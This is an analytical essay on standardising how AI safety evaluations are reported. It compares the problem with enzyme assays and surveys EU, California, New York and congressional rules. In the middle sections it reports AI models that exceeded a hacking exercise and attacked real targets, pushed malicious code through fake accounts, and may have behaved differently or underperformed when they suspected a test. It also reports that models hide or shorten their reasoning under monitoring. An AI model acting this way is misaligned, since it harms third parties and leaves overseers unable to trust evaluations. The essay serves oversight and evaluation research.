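Temperature changes a buffer's pH. Most laboratories set the pH at about 20 °C and then warm or cool the mixture to the assay temperature. The pH of HEPES, a common buffer, falls by roughly 0.014 per degree, so a solution set to pH 7.5 at 20 °C is about pH 7.26 at 37 °C. An author who reports this as "pH 7.5, 37 °C" has stated the intended pH rather than the pH at which the enzyme worked. Halling and colleagues accept that others can repeat such an assay if the paper explains the procedure, but prefer authors to measure the pH at the assay temperature, with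 an electrode calibrated at that temperature.

Even a measured value can be ambiguous. A 2010 paper co-written by Halling gives a pH of 6.5 for a buffer that contains glycerol, without specifying what the value refers to. It could be the pH before the experimenters added the glycerol, the reading in the mixture from an electrode calibrated in plain buffer, or a value on a special pH scale for water with 25% glycerol.

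Level 1A has the comment "How was it measured?" beside assay pH but not beside assay temperature. An AI checklist could put this question beside every setting that is important and easy to get wrong.

| Setting | Intended value | What the tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | Whether a trial connection from inside the test environment fails, and whether outside addresses appear in the transcripts |
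| Model version | Name and date | Score on reference tasks before and after the test |
| Reasoning effort | High | Tokens used on each task |
| Memory | Recommended amount | Peak use, and the number of attempts that ran out |
| Filters | Off | Whether requests that the filters normally block get through |

None of these checks is difficult, and software could run most of them automatically. They are imperfect, because a trial connection covers only the addresses tested. But a tester who had tried to reach an ordinary website from inside the exercise before the first run would probably have found the misconfiguration.

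AISI has moved in this direction since its own July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes real-time monitoring of evaluations and tighter controls on internet access. AISI introduced these measures for security, but the monitoring could also expose a false setting during the test.

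### When the model suspects a test

A model's belief about its situation can change its behaviour, and testers cannot set that belief directly. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology experiments, in which people act differently when they know they are being studied. A model that recognises a safety test might deliberately perform badly, or behave better than usual, so that its developer releases it or does not change its values. Testers can make the files and instructions more realistic, but suspicion also depends on the model, so two models can hold different beliefs about the same test.

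AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can raise this possibility, dismiss it and carry on as normal, so the figure does not show how often the model was sure of it or behaved differently because of it.

Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It comes from different transcripts and uses a narrower definition. An investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The two figures are compatible, but they would appear to conflict in a checklist that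 only had a box for "evaluation awareness (%)".

Neither figure shows whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on the model for this omission. Comparison depends on what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model were perfectly invariant, testers could ignore its awareness.

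A rise in how often a model suspects it is being tested can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose an old and a new model both do something harmful in 15% of the runs in which they suspect nothing and in 2.5% of the runs in which they suspect a test. The old model suspects a test in 40% of runs, so its overall rate of harm is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%. The new model suspects a test in 90% of runs, so its overall rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 3.75%. The new model looks much safer, but only because it suspects a test more often.

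Something like this may have affected a real comparison. Anthropic rebuilt one of its misconfigured exercises as an actual simulation and ran several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave in the real world.

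AISI also found that newer models behaved better in its replays of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since a model became less prone to the kind of biased reasoning seen in the incidents when Anthropic added more alignment exercises to its training. But this does not rule out awareness as part of the cause.

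### How to measure what a model believes

Chemists also control pH indirectly, by adding acid or base and measuring the result with an electrode calibrated in solutions of known pH. Testers can measure a model's beliefs in several ways, but they have no equally dependable reference for calibrating those measurements.

Anthropic tried five methods on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and they gave different answers.

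| Method | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's written reasoning | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | Models do not write down everything that affects their actions |
| Ask it questions afterwards | It sometimes admitted that its actions might cause real harm | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outsider would see them |
| Show the evidence to fresh copies of the model | They were much more likely to take the evidence as real | They had not seen the hours of work that came before |
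| Edit the evidence and rerun the model | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | The rerun is itself a simulation |
| Examine its internal activity | Its statements may sometimes not have matched its internal state | Anthropic calls this evidence weak |

The choice of method changed Anthropic's conclusion. In July it relied mainly on the models' written reasoning and reported that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its written reasoning.

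Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes tests in which models solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often they do it unprompted.

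Telling a model that it is being monitored can change the result. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. So if a new model mentions tests less often than an old one, it may suspect tests less often, or it may just be writing down less of its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

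The nearest thing to a calibration solution is a set of transcripts whose origin the testers know. Testers can mix transcripts from tests and real use, then measure how well the model tells them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both models' ability to make this distinction and their propensity to make it. A checklist should keep the two separate, because a model that can spot a test when asked may seldom consider the question during ordinary work.

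### What to report about suspicion

A useful entry would state how often the model suspected a test, how suspicion was defined and measured, and the results with and without suspicion. Those separate results are the most informative part of the entry and the hardest to supply. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 500 runs and never does anything harmful, the 480 suspicious runs put its true rate of harm under suspicion below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the other 20 runs show only that its rate without suspicion is below about 14%.

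Sorting runs by whether the model was suspicious does not show what the suspicion caused, because the runs without it may be the shorter or easier ones, in which the model had less opportunity to do harm. A better method is to edit the evidence in one situation and rerun the model, as Anthropic did. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similar edits changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour far less. A checklist could include an item for the result of at least one such comparison.

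There is some dispute about how to count bad behaviour by a model that says it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat it as important evidence, although one could argue that it proves little, just as shooting people in a video game does not show that a person is violent. In replays of AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

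A false setting cannot explain this case, because AISI deliberately switched on internet access, as Anthropic confirms. The video-game comparison works only if the player has good reason to think it is a game. When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour therefore deserves more weight than its good behaviour, which the suspicion might explain.

Sometimes the right entry will be that the test supports no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. AISI published results from its 297 scenarios about sabotage of safety research, but gives growing evaluation awareness as one reason to interpret the results cautiously.

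### Whether anyone can compare such results

A sceptic might conclude that a reporting rule is pointless because a long list of conditions would only make incomparable numbers look scientific. Providers retire commercial models, so outsiders cannot repeat old tests. Newer models may be better at recognising tests, so the same procedure may not create the same conditions. Testers may not discover that a setting was wrong for months, if at all.

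Neither AI testers nor enzymologists can hold every condition fixed. Enzyme samples decay and run out, but enzymologists still compare results by tying them to things that change less. AI testers can do the same in three ways.

Providers could keep dated snapshots, which would have to include the standing instructions, filters and default settings as well as the weights. They would not have to keep offering old snapshots to customers, as long as an auditor could have them run again. If someone found a false setting seven months later, as Anthropic did, testers could repeat the test properly. People who rely on the current version would still need recent tests, because a snapshot cannot show how the service behaves today.

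Repeated reference runs can connect tests made at different times. A tester could compare each new model with its predecessor while both are available, linking the newest model to one that is no longer available. Errors build up along this chain, so if each link has a standard error of 1.5 points, four links have a standard error of 1.5 × √4, or 3 points. Using a stored open model as the reference avoids this buildup, but the model will eventually be too weak to be useful, since a model that fails every task would get the same score if the test became harder.

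Logged measurements let people correct errors that nobody noticed at the time. They helped Anthropic find out which runs had internet access, although the company had to search an enormous number of transcripts.

These remedies work better against changing services and false settings than against suspicion. In principle, testers could compare two models as if both suspected a test equally often, just as epidemiologists compare death rates in two countries as if both had the same mix of ages. In the example with overall rates of 10% and 3.75%, this would correctly show no difference between the models. But the method requires a trustworthy measure of suspicion and enough runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, and a model that suspects a test 96% of the time produces very few such runs.

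Comparisons of capability are more reliable, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when it is trying its best, though testers still have to consider whether it is underperforming on purpose. In tests of ordinary behaviour, a lower rate of harm in a more suspicious model is not yet good evidence that the model is safer.

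## Who could make AI evaluation reporting mandatory

Biochemistry journals are well placed to enforce a reporting list, though few do. Authors want to publish, so an editor can hold a paper back until it is complete. The editor can read the methods section and supplementary files, send them to people who run similar assays, and reject the paper if something important is missing. When the paper is published, readers learn the conditions along with the result. Journals are less able to verify what is reported, since referees rarely repeat an experiment.

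Most important results about AI models never reach a journal editor. Developers publish them in their own model reports, often on the day they release the model, and nobody outside the company can send a report back for more detail. To take the journal's place, a gatekeeper would have to compel developers to report, and it would have to see the test conditions, verify them and make sure the public learns them.

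### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

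The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A developer that refuses to sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", together with the tasks, the scoring method and "how the model was elicited". The signatory must also compare the scores with any existing human scores and with results from other model versions and evaluation settings. The measure covers conditions as well as results, so a summary would not satisfy it.

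Other measures address gaps in past model reports. The developer must supply the system prompt. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited, which should help to distinguish inability from refusal. Finally, it must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 met STREAM's similar criterion.

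However, Measure 7.3 does not name individual settings, so a developer could write several pages about elicitation and leave out the token limit. The AI Office would need an expert to notice the omission.

The Code is stricter than STRENDA about raw data. STRENDA only encourages authors to deposit it, while the European Commission's text of the Code requires "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples may miss a rare fault. In the airline benchmark, where half the tasks were faulty, five random samples would include a faulty task about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If one task in ten were faulty, the chance would fall to 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. It would also have to trust the developer to choose the samples at random.

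The Code gives independent evaluators some of a referee's powers as well. Under Measure 3.5, developers give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay the findings by more than 30 business days. But developers set the criteria for selecting evaluators, and models that count as similarly safe to an existing one are exempt. The access is meant for monitoring models already on the market, so these evaluators cannot hold up a model's release because its report is incomplete.

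The public learns much less than the AI Office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU has developers disclose information directly to regulators, while California has them publish it on their websites. The AI Office could tell from two full model reports whether their scores are comparable, but an outside researcher with only the published scores could not.

### California, New York and the duty to publish summaries

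The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The bill's opening findings call for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative part requires much less. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Disclosures that match industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required". A developer could probably comply with a paragraph stating that it tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons and found it below the danger threshold, without disclosing the prompt, the scaffold or the token budget.

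The state could still enforce a reporting list indirectly through SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they incorporate standards and industry best practices. If a developer promised in its framework to report its tests according to STREAM, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. But the developer could choose not to make the promise, or could withdraw it later as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

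In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify their claims. The statute protects whistleblowers, but it gives no agency the power to verify those claims by running tests or routinely demanding transcripts. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

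SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly reported "no internet access", unaware that a misconfiguration had allowed it, would probably not have broken the law. That seems fair, since a harsh penalty might discourage companies from looking for such mistakes. But SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct a published report when they find a mistake.

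Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same duty to publish summaries. The law firm Davis Polk puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut these from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act's penalty of $1,000 a day applies only to a separate filing about a company's ownership and contact details.

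For reporting, the most important difference between New York's law and California's is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this broad power with California's law, which does not give it to the agency in charge. New York could try to define an adequate summary as one that includes details such as the model version, token limit and number of runs. A developer might object in court that such a list goes beyond a "summary", so the outcome is uncertain.

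| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All those relevant to systemic risk | Summary | Summary |
| Test conditions | Methods, scoring and elicitation | No express duty | No express duty, but the regulator can write rules |
| Raw data | Five random samples per evaluation, more on request | None | None |
| Main reader | AI Office | Public | Public |
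| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states also require large developers to send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers models that a journal or similar body would not see, because the company has published nothing about them. But the summaries are confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law.

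MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped third-party audits from both laws, so neither state requires them. Federal action could also weaken both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that these two could be prime targets.

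### Proposals in Congress

People disagree about whether a duty to disclose is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Both could be right, since reporting can show that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release.

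Three bills before Congress would give the federal government the power to make AI evaluation reporting mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills are not yet law, and they would not override stronger state laws.

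The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. These evaluators could see the test conditions directly, without depending on a form. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but independent organisations would do the verification. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, from July 2026, included model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

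These bills provide for stronger compulsion and verification than the state laws, but they may do less for the public, who might learn only that a model had passed. To compare results between developers, other researchers would need the conditions and scores as well as the decision. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

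The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a mandatory federal testing requirement would constrain companies only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the capacity to carry it out. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. A single office could also closely read every report from five companies, which would be harder in enzymology, where researchers publish some 3,000 papers a year across many journals.

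Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. How much this improves reporting will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### Leaderboards, conferences, evaluators and buyers

A benchmark's owner can refuse to list a result. The ARC Prize Foundation left o3's high-effort score off its leaderboard because the model had returned only 37 of 100 answers, which the Foundation knew because it had run the test itself. An owner that keeps its questions private has more power, because nobody can take the test without its help. But developers can publish scores on public benchmarks without asking anyone, and they can choose benchmarks with less demanding owners.

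Every Eval Ever also requires certain fields in each record, but Batzner and colleagues kept these to a minimum so that the repository could include existing results that a fuller standard would exclude. The repository can therefore accept a record that omits the temperature or token limit.

The requirements are stricter for MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies that enter must submit code, log files and a description of their system to MLCommons, the industry group that runs the tests. A program checks each entry, and rival companies review it before publication. MLCommons can reject entries that break the rules, and it restricts how companies may use the MLPerf name to advertise unreviewed results.

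Rivals are good reviewers of MLPerf results because they understand the technology and gain from finding a fault. Capability scores would be harder to review this way, since companies might have to show competitors their scaffolds and prompts. MLPerf is also voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away, which would be a serious weakness in a safety test.

Conferences, like journals, can enforce reporting rules by rejecting papers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has rejected papers submitted without its checklist, which covers experimental settings, statistical uncertainty and computing resources. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it, so a paper with a completed checklist may still lack the information. The rule also does not cover model reports that developers publish without submitting them to the conference.

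Independent evaluators can insist on reporting the full conditions of their own tests, and they can often verify a developer's claims better than a referee could. But they usually cannot compel developers to give them access to models. In September, the UK institute reportedly did not receive some new models before release. The access rules in the EU Code would strengthen evaluators' position, at least for models already on the market.

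Large buyers can require reporting through their contracts. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed the test conditions for the scores it advertises, and could rerun some of the tests before paying. Much of what the buyer learned would probably stay confidential, and smaller customers would have less bargaining power.

| Gatekeeper | Can it compel? | Can it see the conditions? | Can it verify them? | Does the public learn them? |
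|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry journal | Yes, by refusing the paper | Those the authors report | Partly, through referees | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Yes, through the AI Act | Yes | Yes, if it has the staff | Not from the full report |
| California | Yes, but only for summaries | Not routinely | Mainly through a lawsuit | Only those in the summary |
| New York | Yes, and it can add rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |
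| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Yes, the government could block release | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Leaderboard that runs its own tests | Only developers who want a place | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Conference | Only authors who submit papers | Those the authors report | Partly, through referees | Yes |
| Independent evaluator | No, unless a law grants access | Yes, for its own tests | Yes, with enough access | If it is free to publish |
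| Large buyer | Yes, its own suppliers | If the contract says so | With its own tests | Rarely |

No existing gatekeeper does all four well. The AI Office comes closest, and its main gap is the easiest to fill. It already has a right to see the test conditions, so the EU would only have to require developers to publish the parts that are neither secret nor dangerous. California would first have to require developers to report the conditions.

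### Objections to a compulsory list

Developers might respond to a compulsory list by publishing fewer tests. SB 53 already gives them some reason to do so, because it requires them to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, and a company that tests less has less to disclose. A reporting rule therefore needs a duty to test alongside it, such as Measure 3.2 of the EU Code, which requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The reporting rule could also cover every test that a developer relies on when deciding to release a model.

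A softer rule might suit other results, such as scores in a product announcement. Developers could publish these without the full evaluation conditions if they labeled them incomplete. Readers would have no less information than they do now, and the label would give developers a reason to report the missing conditions.

A second worry is that developers would fill in the form without disclosing much. Google's model reports already contain entries such as "default sampling settings", which would fill a field without giving the settings. Requiring numbers and files instead of descriptions can prevent some of this. For example, the software that runs a test can export the token limit. Other entries, such as the effort put into elicitation, need an expert to judge them. A regulator could also rerun a few tests each year, choosing them only after the reports had arrived so that developers could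 not know which entries it would check.

There are good reasons to keep some details from the public, and existing laws allow for it. Under SB 53, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine describes similar rules in New York. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator may be able to recover it later. But the developer decides what is necessary, and SB 53 has no procedure for an independent expert to review a redaction before publication. A reporting rule could add one, using the kind of confidential access that some institutes and auditors already have.

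Reporting also takes time, and the people who write the reports may also run the safety tests. It would take even more time if several authorities asked for slightly different documents. Maheshwari and colleagues have tried to solve this problem for internal models with a single reporting standard meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. Test conditions should be easier to harmonise, because one exported file could go to all three. The work would fall mainly on a few very large companies.

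The last objection is that a legal list could tie developers to outdated methods. This would be a serious problem if the law prescribed how to run the tests. For example, if the law had fixed the UK institute's old cap of 2.5 million tokens, official results would now greatly understate what the newest models can do. A reporting rule avoids this problem because testers choose their own cap and report it. But the list of settings they must report can still go out of date as testers discover new ones that matter.

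### A fixed list or one that experts revise

When a list is written into a statute, everyone can read it, developers know what they must do, and a court can decide whether they did it. But only the legislature can change it. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends updates. The review is only required to cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the department can recommend changing who has to report but does not have to consider what they report.

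The STRENDA Commission can revise its lists without asking a legislature, and in 2021 it added the recommendation on raw data. Every Eval Ever works in a similar way. Anyone can propose a change to its format, the community reviews it, and the core maintainers settle disputes. Batzner and colleagues also collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less formal comments from about 110 more.

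Neither body can punish anyone for ignoring its list. The natural solution is for a legislature to decide who has to report, to whom, and what happens if they don't, while a technical body maintains the list of conditions. Each report would name the version of the list it followed, so that nobody could later accuse a developer of omitting a field that did not exist at the time.

This arrangement would give the technical body real power, and developers would have a strong interest in controlling it. They know the most about running the tests, so it would be unwise to exclude them. But a company whose scores depend on an unusually powerful scaffold might prefer a list that did not mention scaffolds. According to the European Commission, signatories of the EU's Code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Such a group can explain what is practical,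 but it would be a poor choice to decide alone what signatories must disclose.

The technical body should therefore include independent evaluators and people who use the results, and a public regulator should approve each new version before it becomes binding. New York's Department of Financial Services could probably do this under its power to make rules, after giving notice and taking comments. Approval would slow revisions, so the list could have an optional part that the technical body could change at any time. A newly discovered condition, such as the memory limit in Anthropic's study, could go there first and become compulsory once other testers confirmed that it mattered.
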